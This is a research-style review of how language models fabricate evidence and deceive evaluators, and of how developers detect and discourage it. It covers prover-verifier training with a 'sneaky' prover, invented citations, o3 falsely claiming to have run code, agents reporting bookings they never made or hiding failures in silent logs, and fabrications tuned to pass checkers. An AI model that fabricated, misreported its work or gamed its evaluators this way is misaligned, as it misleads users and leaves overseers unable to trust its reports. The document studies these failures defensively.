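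When the prover was rewarded only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to the same problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding only correctness therefore doesn't guarantee a useful justification.

The researchers then trained the two models in alternating rounds. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then learned two roles, selected by its prompt. In the helpful role it had to write correct, convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role it had to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. The next verifier trained on solutions from both. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch, the prover's reward was

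- V′ if V′ was positive and the solution fitted the role
- −V′ if V′ was positive and the solution didn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ was zero or negative.

Among solutions with above-average scores, a helpful prover gains from being more convincing when it is right and loses from it when it is wrong. The answer key thus makes persuasion less rewarding for wrong answers than for right ones, which is the condition that Spence's signal needs. Training the verifier on the sneaky solutions also updates its beliefs about which features wrong solutions have, whereas the evaluator in the table still relies on the old likelihood ratio.

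Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, more of these solutions were correct than the starting model's, and they were as easy for people to check, but no easier. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

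Training was unstable when the verifier was about 10,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by the computing power used to train each. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they didn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

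A variant closer to ordinary RLHF rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, not for being right. The researchers still retrained the verifier between rounds on solutions labelled right or wrong, and it generally became harder to exploit. But people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This result also comes from a flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that training a prover to convince a retrained verifier isn't enough to help people judge its solutions.

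The main limitation is that the method needs correct answers for training, which developers lack for the questions where they most need help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on varied problems with known answers would also justify its other answers clearly, but they trained only on school maths. Solutions in school maths are also unusually easy to check because they contain almost everything a reader needs, whereas a reader checking a claim about a court ruling has to find the ruling, however clearly the claim is written.

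The method also reduced accuracy compared with rewarding correctness alone, from about 80% to 60% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by using two models: a solver that learns to get the right answer, and a translator that rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in roughly the original way. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because Kim and Lee's version of the original did not let the model reason before writing its proof.

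The translator is supposed to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and it did so 99.8% of the time. About 43% of its solutions therefore argued for wrong answers. They generally became shorter and better organised during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could spot the errors in them.

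## Fabricated evidence in language models

A language model can cite an invented court case as easily as a real one, and a reader who doesn't look up the case can't tell which it is.

### Kinds of fabricated evidence

Suppose someone asks a model whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The drug does not, but the model says it does. The table lists five ways the model could support its answer.

| Kind | Example | What would expose it |
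|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The model cites a 2019 trial that nobody ran | Searching for the trial |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | It cites a real trial of the drug that measured only cholesterol | Reading the trial |
| Selective quotation | It quotes a sentence saying that patients' blood pressure fell, but not the next one, which says that it fell as much with a placebo | Reading the rest of the page |
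| Claimed action that never happened | It says it searched a register of trials, but it had no search tool | A record of its tool use that it can't edit |
| Reason made up afterwards | It says yes because the question hinted at yes, then explains the answer by the drug's effect on the kidneys | Removing the hint and asking again |

Evaluators can search for a cited title in seconds. Catching a selective quotation takes longer because the quotation may contain nothing false, so they have to read the source and recognise which omissions matter.

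A model can make up an explanation after reaching its decision, and readers may never be able to tell from the explanation, because the reasons can be good ones. *The Silent Judge* (2025) cites research on explanations that contain reasoning the model did not use to reach its decision. Haverals and Martin's AI judges may have given such explanations when they criticized a passage they had praised before the researchers swapped the authors' names.

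### Rates in law and research

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites early tests in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Much of the later evidence comes from law, probably because opposing lawyers and judges look cases up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (false or unsupported output), 1,264 of them from 2026. This count depends on how many people use AI to write court filings and how often anyone checks them, so it doesn't give an error rate.

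Magesh and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered test of commercial legal research tools that search a database of legal documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, though some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. That figure includes misstatements of the law as well as invented cases.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

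Research agents, which search the web and write reports with links, make a different kind of error. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts. An AI judge made the last two checks, after the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The table shows some of the results.

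| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These agents rarely gave a dead link, presumably because they could copy addresses from their search results. In 2,159 checks, only one of GPT-5.4's links failed to open, but fewer than half supported the agent's claim, so a working link was almost no evidence that the page supported it.

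The last column may overstate the problem. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers' program applied it to every earlier sentence that had no link of its own, so a sentence stating the agent's own conclusion could count as unsupported. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes, because every success rate it reports is a multiple of one thirtieth.

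More research reduced the share of claims that were supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working and relevant links stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Agents that search more may also attempt more detailed claims, which would lower the share even if they read each source equally well.

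### Missing knowledge or learned appearance

One explanation for invented sources is that the model hasn't learned a real one and generates the most plausible substitute. Another is that training rewarded answers that looked supported, and an invented source looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check.

Both explanations may be true. The model can't give a real source because it lacks the knowledge, and the reward may explain why it invents one instead of admitting that it has none.

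Language models may invent sources because they lack knowledge or because training rewards them for citing sources. An experiment could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for each source it cites and the other only for sources that exist. Both copies would invent sources about equally often if missing knowledge were the whole explanation, but the first would invent more if the reward matters.

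Yue and Vance studied something close to fabricated evidence, although their experiments used short answers without sources. One copy of Llama, trained with a lenient judge, gave more wrong answers than another copy trained with the answer key. Both copies started with the same knowledge, so the reward affected how often the model guessed.

Another clue is whether a model can identify its own fabrications. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the rules, and *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports its results on five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated.

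A confession is thus about 4.5 times as likely when the model has hallucinated as when it has not. The model had useful information about which of its answers were unreliable, or gained it through fine-tuning, but still gave those answers. It may have confessed whenever its confidence was low, which would also explain the false confessions.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has noticed it lacks the information it needs. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, points to an example in OpenAI's *o1 system card* where the model could not supply a real web address and planned to write a plausible-looking one. Missing knowledge explains why the model couldn't give a real address, but not why it hid this.

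### A preregistered study of invented citations

Naboulsi compared versions of the same models saved at successive stages of training. The study's main analysis covers 12 versions, four each of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion:

- the base model, which has only learned to continue text
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers
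- the model after preference training, where it learns from comparisons of outputs
- the final model, which for the two Llama models means after reinforcement learning.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, the statistical models and the rules for excluding data before querying any language model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third asked for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for sources that don't exist. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure that no real source matched those in the last group.

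Each model answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second added a request for at least two citations. The third included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. The fourth included a request for an answer about as long as the one with citations, but didn't mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers.

Naboulsi checked the citations against databases of papers and court cases, then had an AI judge with web search check those the databases hadn't confirmed. A citation to a real work counted as real even if the year was wrong, but a real title listed with another work's authors counted as invented. An answer counted as containing a fabrication if any of its citations was invented.

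The largest effect came from asking for citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Plain question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Longer answers explain only part of the increase. When the prompt asked the trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of answers contained an invented citation, 28 percentage points fewer than when it asked for citations.

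The number of citations matters more. The prompt that asked for citations raised the average across all the models from 0.87 to 1.48 per answer, and each extra citation could be an invented one. If every citation had a 40% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contained at least one invented citation would be 40% with one citation and 64% with two. Models that cited more would therefore look worse even if each citation were just as reliable.

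Naboulsi later added three models and adjusted for the number of citations. The odds ratio, which measures how much more the prompt affected trained models than base models, fell from 6.75 to 2.28. The adjusted figure doesn't isolate a change in each citation's reliability, because the prompt itself changed how many citations the models gave.

One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, also complicates the comparison with base models. It invented citations in 48% of its answers to plain questions and 72% when asked for citations, much like the trained models. Naboulsi could not explain this. The three original base models had low rates mainly because they seldom cited anything. For example, OLMo 2's base version cited something in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version.

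Telling models that they could admit uncertainty reduced the share of answers containing a citation to 32%, from 68% for the plain question. A request for evidence may therefore do less harm if the model is also allowed to answer that it has none.

### When the inventions appear in training

Models fabricated evidence much more often as training progressed. For questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final models. Most of the increase came early. Across all questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high as for base models after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high after both later stages.

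This weakens the explanation that evaluators rewarded fake sources, since supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, without evaluators judging the model's own answers. A model that imitates answers full of references may learn to write references whether or not it knows any. Evaluators could still have influenced the model indirectly if people chose the example answers because they looked well supported.

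Naboulsi predicted that fabrications would increase most for obscure sources, but they did not. The study had planned to include 23 models. With 12, it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the odds ratio for the extra increase was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With 15, the chance was 83% and the odds ratio was 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction.

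The prediction assumed that missing knowledge would affect obscure and nonexistent sources equally, since the model can produce neither, while a reward for looking supported would affect them differently. But an evaluator who never checks sources rewards an invented one just as much when no real one exists. The failed prediction is therefore only weak evidence against the reward explanation.

Naboulsi also examined the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter model. A simple classifier trained on this activity distinguished invented citations from real ones with an AUC of 0.886 on new questions, and question difficulty did not explain its success. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's activity thus carried information about which citations were invented, but Naboulsi warns that this doesn't mean the model knew they were invented.

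The measurements have several weaknesses. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, about 78% of the citations the AI judge labeled invented really were, and the judge caught about 78% of the invented ones. Partway through the study, the share of citations the judge labeled invented rose from 37% to 49% and never returned to its earlier level. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so it probably doesn't explain the rise during training, but the percentages themselves are less certain.

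The original plan was also to accept every citation that the databases had confirmed, but a hand check found that only 12 of 20 were right. Naboulsi then had 6,852 of the confirmed citations rechecked. Under the original plan, asking for citations raised the trained models' rate from 31.7% to 57.2%, a smaller but still large increase.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The trained models may just be better at following instructions, so that a model asked for two sources supplies two whether or not it knows any. The study can't rule this out because it didn't change the reward during training. It also didn't test commercial models and doesn't address intent to deceive.

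### Do evaluators reward false support?

The reward explanation also holds only if evaluators prefer answers with false support. Invented statistics helped persuade at least one evaluator in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Several experiments on AI judges have tested the effect of false support more directly.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked judges to choose between two answers, then had GPT-4 add an invented citation to one answer and asked the judges to choose again. One of their examples cites an imaginary textbook to support the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. The table shows how often each judge repeated its original choice.

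| Judge | Nothing changed | Invented citation added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The invented citation changed many of ChatGPT's choices and hardly any of GPT-4 Turbo's. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books and quotations. The two columns use different numbers of answer pairs (439 and 150) and count every change of choice, including any where the judge turned against the answer with the citation. But Ye and colleagues describe judges openly favouring answers because they contained citations. They also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which fabricated citations made AI judges less accurate.

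Judges may also do little to discourage false statements. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered a model's answers and had GPT-4o mini score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sarcasm affects every sentence and the error only one. Still, the judge's instructions listed correctness first, and a more appealing style could easily outweigh a 13% penalty.

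All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. GPT-4o also did poorly as a judge in a later test on legal writing, although it was given the correct legal analysis. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o in every case gave the models' work higher marks than the human examiners did, and it largely missed the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners had identified.

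Naboulsi tested which features of citations a careless evaluator might reward. A simple scoring model used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and publications looked. On answers from a family of models it hadn't been trained on, it scored the final model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. This fell to 52% among pairs with equal numbers of citations, nearly all of which were ties, so the scores depended mostly on the number of citations.

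This scoring model seems to have learned from the outputs of base and trained models rather than from people's choices. The result shows that rewarding the number of sources would favour models that invent more of them, but it doesn't show that raters or commercial reward models count sources.

### Actions that never happened

A model can also support an answer by describing work it didn't do. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), researchers at Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code and found that it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

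When users questioned the model, it often invented more. One user asked for a large prime number, and the model gave a number and described how it had tested it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error and said it could no longer recover the original. A user who asked only whether the model had tested the number would have received a detailed and reassuring reply.

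Transluce found this behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, and suggested several explanations. A reward for correct final answers doesn't penalise a false account of how the model reached them. These models also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how the model had found a number, it could no longer check and may have made up a plausible answer.

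Imitation may explain some of the details. People who write about their calculations often have laptops, so a model trained on their writing may describe one too. Imitation explains the pointless claim about a laptop better than it explains the claim of a copying error, which helped the model avoid blame.

Training on users' ratings can lead a model to claim actions it never took. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, for example, learned to report bookings it hadn't made. A record of tool use would expose such claims, provided that the system writes the record and the model can't change it.

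### What changes when someone checks the evidence

Developers can make it harder for a model to invent evidence by requiring it to quote text it has retrieved. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in 2021, was an early attempt. It searched the web and collected passages from the pages it visited. Raters saw these passages when they compared answers, so they could judge whether the passages supported each answer without doing their own research.

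DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described in 2022, allowed only quotations that appeared word for word in a source. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a more open-ended set.

Exact quotation prevents invented quotes, but a genuine quote can still be selective or support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Nakano and colleagues raised a related concern that if raters see only the passages WebGPT has chosen, training may reward it for picking convincing passages instead of representing the evidence fairly.

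More recent systems include the check in the reward. The research agent DR Tulu (2025), for example, earns part of its reward for citations whose retrieved text supports the claim. This changes what a false citation is worth. Suppose a model earns 1 for a source that passes a check, loses c for one that fails, and gets 0 for giving no source. If an invented source passes with probability b, its expected reward is

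b − c · (1 − b)

Inventing a source is worse on average than giving none when the penalty for being caught, c, is greater than b / (1 − b), where b is the chance that the checker misses the invention. Naboulsi's AI judge missed about 22% of the invented citations in the hand-checked sample. At that miss rate, a penalty above 0.28 would be enough, so the checker doesn't have to be perfect.

However, the policy can produce fabrications that are more likely than average to pass. Naboulsi suspects that a quick search often confirms that a court case exists without confirming its volume and page number. If a citation to a real case with the wrong volume or page number passes 90% of the time and the penalty is 1, its expected reward is 0.8, and training would make this kind of error more common. Cundy and Gleave's models similarly shifted towards lies that the detector was likely to miss.

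The checker's effect also depends on what it tests. Onweller and colleagues' agents already gave working links almost every time, so rewarding working links would hardly improve them. Rewarding relevant pages would still leave many claims unsupported. Only checking each claim against the page's contents targets the agents' main weakness, and this relies on an AI judge that can misread the page.

A checker may also be unable to open the source. Onweller and colleagues counted pages behind a paywall as failed links. In one large batch from Naboulsi's study, nearly a quarter of the inconclusive verdicts on citations mentioned that a website had refused access. If a reward treats such citations as failures, a model could learn to cite a free web page over a better medical journal. If it accepts them, the model could learn to cite sources that the checker can't open.

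Checking citations one at a time also misses evidence that the model left out. In the blood pressure example, the claim is consistent with the quoted sentence, and a checker would learn about the placebo group only by reading the next sentence. If the contrary evidence is in a trial that the model never mentions, the checker would have to search for it without knowing whether it exists.

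## Whether any level of suspicion can replace checking

Checking takes time, and some answers cannot be checked. A developer might hope that evaluators with the right amount of suspicion could reward correct answers without checking them. Psychologists can examine this idea with signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions on uncertain evidence.

### Discrimination and strictness

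Suppose an evaluator scores every answer by how right it looks and approves those that score above some threshold. The scores of wrong answers and right answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. The evaluator's discrimination is the distance between the two means, and their strictness is how high the threshold is.

| Threshold | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gap |
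|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Neutral (0.5) | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Strict (1.5) | 31% | 7% | 24 points |

Trust and suspicion move the threshold but not the two curves. For example, an evaluator who follows Bayes' rule might approve any answer they are more than 50% confident in. They would use the neutral threshold if they started out undecided, the lenient one if they started out 73% confident, and the strict one if they started out 27% confident.

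If approval earns a reward of 1, the gap in approval rates between right and wrong answers is the average reward gained by replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Making a wrong answer look as good as a right one gains the same reward on average, because the evaluator sees only how the answer looks. Greater suspicion raises the threshold for approval, but that changes both gains by the same amount, so no level of suspicion rewards being right more than looking right.

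Once a model's wrong answers look exactly like its right ones, the curves coincide and the gap is zero at every threshold. Zhou's maths judge moved most of the way towards this point during training. It kept accepting 96% of right answers, while its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 65% to 91%. If its scores followed bell curves like these, the largest gap that any threshold could have produced fell from 51 points to 16, so a stricter threshold would have widened the final gap of 5 points but could not have raised it above 16.

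Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones helps more than changing the threshold for approval. If a check increases the distance between the means for right and wrong answers from 1 standard deviation to 2, an evaluator using the neutral threshold approves 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, a gap of 68 points. When Kassin and colleagues told police investigators that half the confessions were false, the investigators changed their threshold but got no better at telling true confessions from false ones.

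Real scores may not follow two bell curves of equal width. If some right answers have a feature that wrong answers never have, a strict evaluator who approves only answers with that feature will never accept a wrong one. But looking for the feature is itself a form of checking, and it works only as long as the model can't produce the feature in a wrong answer.

### A perfectly calibrated rater

Perhaps raters need the right amount of suspicion rather than more of it. Lang and colleagues describe an ideal rater who knows the exact policy, reasons perfectly, and therefore estimates the policy's average return correctly. This rater still misjudges individual answers, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. If a model is right 70% of the time and the rater can't check anything, the rater values every answer at 0.7. That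 overestimates the 30% of answers that are wrong by 0.7 and underestimates the 70% that are right by 0.3. Averaged over all answers, the error in each direction is 0.21.

A rater who knows the exact policy is unrealistic, because they would already know how often it hides errors or gets things wrong, which is what the developer wanted the evaluation to find out. They would also have to learn this again after every update.

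A rater who knows a policy's average accuracy but doesn't check its answers may still be unable to rank two of them. If the policy is right 70% of the time, the rater values a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question at 0.7 each, and can only guess which is better. Training relies on differences between outputs, so these equal ratings provide no signal. The rater would correctly value a better policy's answers at 0.8, but only because they already knew that the policy was better.

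A belief that was correct before training can also lead the model away from a good policy. In the earlier example, the agent that installs graphics drivers has only a 10% chance of installing CUDA successfully, so its best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. If the agent already does this and the rater correctly believes that a silent log never hides a failure, the rater values a silent log at 1. By Lang and colleagues' formulas, trying the installation and hiding any errors then has an observed return of 2.0 (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1), although its true return is −3.4. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to stop after the drivers and more likely to try the installation and hide any errors.

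Suppose the rater now correctly believes that every silent log means a failure. The rater values a silent log at −5, and the highest observed return, −2.5, comes from trying the installation with full logging. The agent switches to that option, which is still much worse than stopping. Because the agent no longer leaves silent logs, the rater gets no new evidence about what they mean.

In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, no way of choosing between outputs would lead the agent to aim for the best outcome. The agent can aim for outcome A, B or C, of which C is the best. The rater can't tell B from C, and aiming for C occasionally produces A by accident. If the rater prefers the look of B and C, the agent aims for B, because that always produces B. If the rater prefers the look of A, the agent aims for A. If the rater has no preference, the agent has no reason to aim for C.

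### Training that allows for the rater's belief

A developer who can't correct the rater's belief might account for it during training. Belief-aware training treats a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought the agent had done, as in the earlier example of the robot hand.

In the NumPy example, a trusting rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5. The learner can infer from other logs that skipping the installation is worth 0. If it also knows the rater's belief, it can work out that success is worth 4.5 / 0.9, or 5. A suspicious rater who thinks success is 10% likely values the same log at 0.5, and 0.5 / 0.1 is also 5. The learner reaches the right value from either rater, so the rater's level of suspicion no longer matters.

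Lang and colleagues gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs in the four simulated cases where standard training had failed. The learner found the best action in three of them. In both NumPy cases the agent used the ordinary installation command, and when CUDA had a 10% chance of success it stopped after installing the drivers. In the fourth case, where CUDA had a 50% chance of success, the agent continued to hide errors.

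That failure comes from an ambiguity in the feedback. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Suppose the rater thinks they are equally likely. Both are actually worth 11, but values of 1 for the honest success and 21 for the other have the same average and would lead to the same choices. A learner that inferred those values would train the agent to hide errors, and more comparisons from the same rater would not correct it.

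The same ambiguity existed when CUDA had a 10% chance of success, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in that case to luck. In another example, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard training does.

Developers would also have to find out what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But beliefs differ from person to person, and Lang and Forré think that developers can't realistically model them exactly. They show that a looser model is enough, in which the developer's list of features can differ from the rater's as long as a linear formula translates one into the other in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. Recovering the rater's values also requires sufficiently varied observations. They suggest building the list from the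 internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

All of these methods assume that the training system has information the rater lacks. In the simulations, the learner had a complete record of what the agent did, as would a developer with full installation logs. A developer with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs could establish that the rater values true claims, but someone would still have to find out whether a particular drug lowers blood pressure.

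### Hiding the source and letting raters abstain

Developers can instead try to reduce the prior's influence by hiding who wrote a text, which takes almost no effort. In the experiment with comments on news articles, people were much more critical of fallacious comments with no label than of those with a human label. But hiding the source doesn't change evaluators' beliefs about the claim itself or about what correct answers look like. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained, even though they didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. Hiding the source can also withhold useful evidence, for example from a rater who knows that a model is poor at law.

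Raters could also leave an answer unrated when they can't judge it. This keeps guesses out of the reward, but the developer gets no feedback on the hardest questions. How the developer scores unrated answers also matters. Suppose they score 0.5, answers the rater recognises as wrong score 0, and answers the rater recognises as right score 1. A model with a 30% chance of being right then does better by writing something the rater can't assess. Dropping unrated answers removes this incentive, but then training never discourages the fabrications among them.

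Abstention depends on raters recognising when they can't judge. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so many of them would probably have rated those answers instead of abstaining.

### Feedback after the outcome

Some answers can be checked later. For example, a shopper who can't tell whether a television has 8K resolution can find out once it arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated customers who had already learned how their purchase turned out.

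The chatbot could see a table of product features, while the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training but the benefit they got from their purchases fell sharply. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained on the later ratings said that none of the options had it.

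The researchers then had 200 people use a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after the conversation, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction after the conversation | Satisfaction after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
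|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so taking a point off every rating out of suspicion would not have revealed which one was worse.

Later ratings help because a chatbot's description of a television doesn't change how good the television is. Liang and colleagues argue that such ratings remove the incentive to mislead even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, since the chatbot's words don't influence those outcomes. But inaccurate outcomes would still lead to rewards for bad advice. In the shopping task, the researchers knew every product's features. If nobody knows the answer to a question, an outcome simulated by a language model can only reflect that model's prior, so the rater is relying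 on a prior again.

Real outcomes would avoid that problem, but they can take months to appear, and collecting them means letting people act on bad advice. They can also be one-sided. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not mark a chatbot down in later ratings for talking them out of a suitable product.

### Combining cheap verdicts with expensive checks

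When full checks are possible but expensive, developers have to decide how many to buy. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on labels for yes-or-no language tasks. In an invented currency, a correct label cost $1 and a less reliable one, produced by a model with 0.5 billion parameters, cost $0.10. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on the cheaper labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks.

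| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but the correct ones still took about half the money. Using the correct labels for the examples the model was least sure about gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are probably too optimistic for RLHF. The small model's mistakes were unintentional, and the larger model learned from a fixed set of labels. In RLHF, the policy writes its own answers and can move towards ones that cheap raters wrongly approve, so those raters' verdicts may become less accurate as training continues. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

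### Random audits

Developers can also use expensive checks as a deterrent. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a fabrication that an audit catches loses 4, and giving no answer earns 0. If the developer audits a random share q of outputs, accepts the rest, and catches every fabrication it audits, a fabrication earns on average

(1 − q) · 1 − q · 4 = 1 − 5q

The model therefore gains from fabricating only when the developer audits fewer than 20% of outputs. If the model can earn 0.5 by answering "I don't know", the threshold falls to 10%. The developer can accept the unaudited outputs on trust, although some may still be wrong.

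Audits that miss some fabrications have to be more frequent. If they catch 78%, as Naboulsi's AI judge did with invented citations, the required audit rate rises from 20% to about 26%. If audits nearly always miss a certain kind of fabrication, no audit rate will deter it.

A larger penalty allows fewer audits. In theory, auditing 1% of outputs is enough with a penalty of 99. But most fabrications would then earn a reward and a few would incur the full penalty, so training would need about 25 times as many examples to estimate the average as precisely as with a penalty of 4. Wrongly penalizing one honest answer would also do far more damage.

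The model must not be able to predict which outputs the developer will audit, or training could concentrate its fabrications in the rest. Suspicion can help choose extra outputs to audit, but a developer who audits only suspicious-looking answers will miss the most convincing fabrications. If nobody can check a certain kind of answer, the developer cannot audit it at all.

Developers can also test the evaluator on planted errors before training begins. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, which topped a public ranking of reward models. They had language models rewrite answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature, then compared the rewards.

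On questions about plausible events that never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, that difference corresponds to preferring the invented version 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred it only 16% of the time. The test takes little work because nobody has to research details of fictitious events, but it can reveal only the biases that a person or model is already looking for.

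### Deciding what to use and what to reward

The strongest argument for suspicion applies to using answers, not to training. If accepting a wrong answer does K times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a user should accept an answer only when they are more than K / (K + 1) confident in it. For example, if a wrong drug dose is 20 times as bad as a delay while someone looks the dose up, the user should be more than about 95% confident before accepting it. A user who is less confident than that and can't check the dose is right to reject it.

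The table applies the three thresholds from the start of this section to 100 answers, 90 of them right. The penalty is 1 for rejecting a right answer and 20 for accepting a wrong one.

| Threshold | Cost of using the verdicts | Gap, as a reward for training |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 144 | 24 points |
| Neutral | 89 | 38 points |
| Strict | 76 | 24 points |

Rejecting everything would produce a loss of 90, and accepting everything would produce a loss of 200. The strict threshold is the best of the three for deciding which answers to use, even though it rejects 69% of the correct ones, but the neutral threshold gives the model the strongest incentive to answer correctly.

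When a filter rejects a correct answer, the user loses that answer but the model doesn't change. If training uses the same mistaken rejection as a reward, the model may generalise from it, as Llama did with former capitals. A developer can therefore filter outputs with a strict judge and train with a different one, as long as the filter's verdicts don't later become training data.

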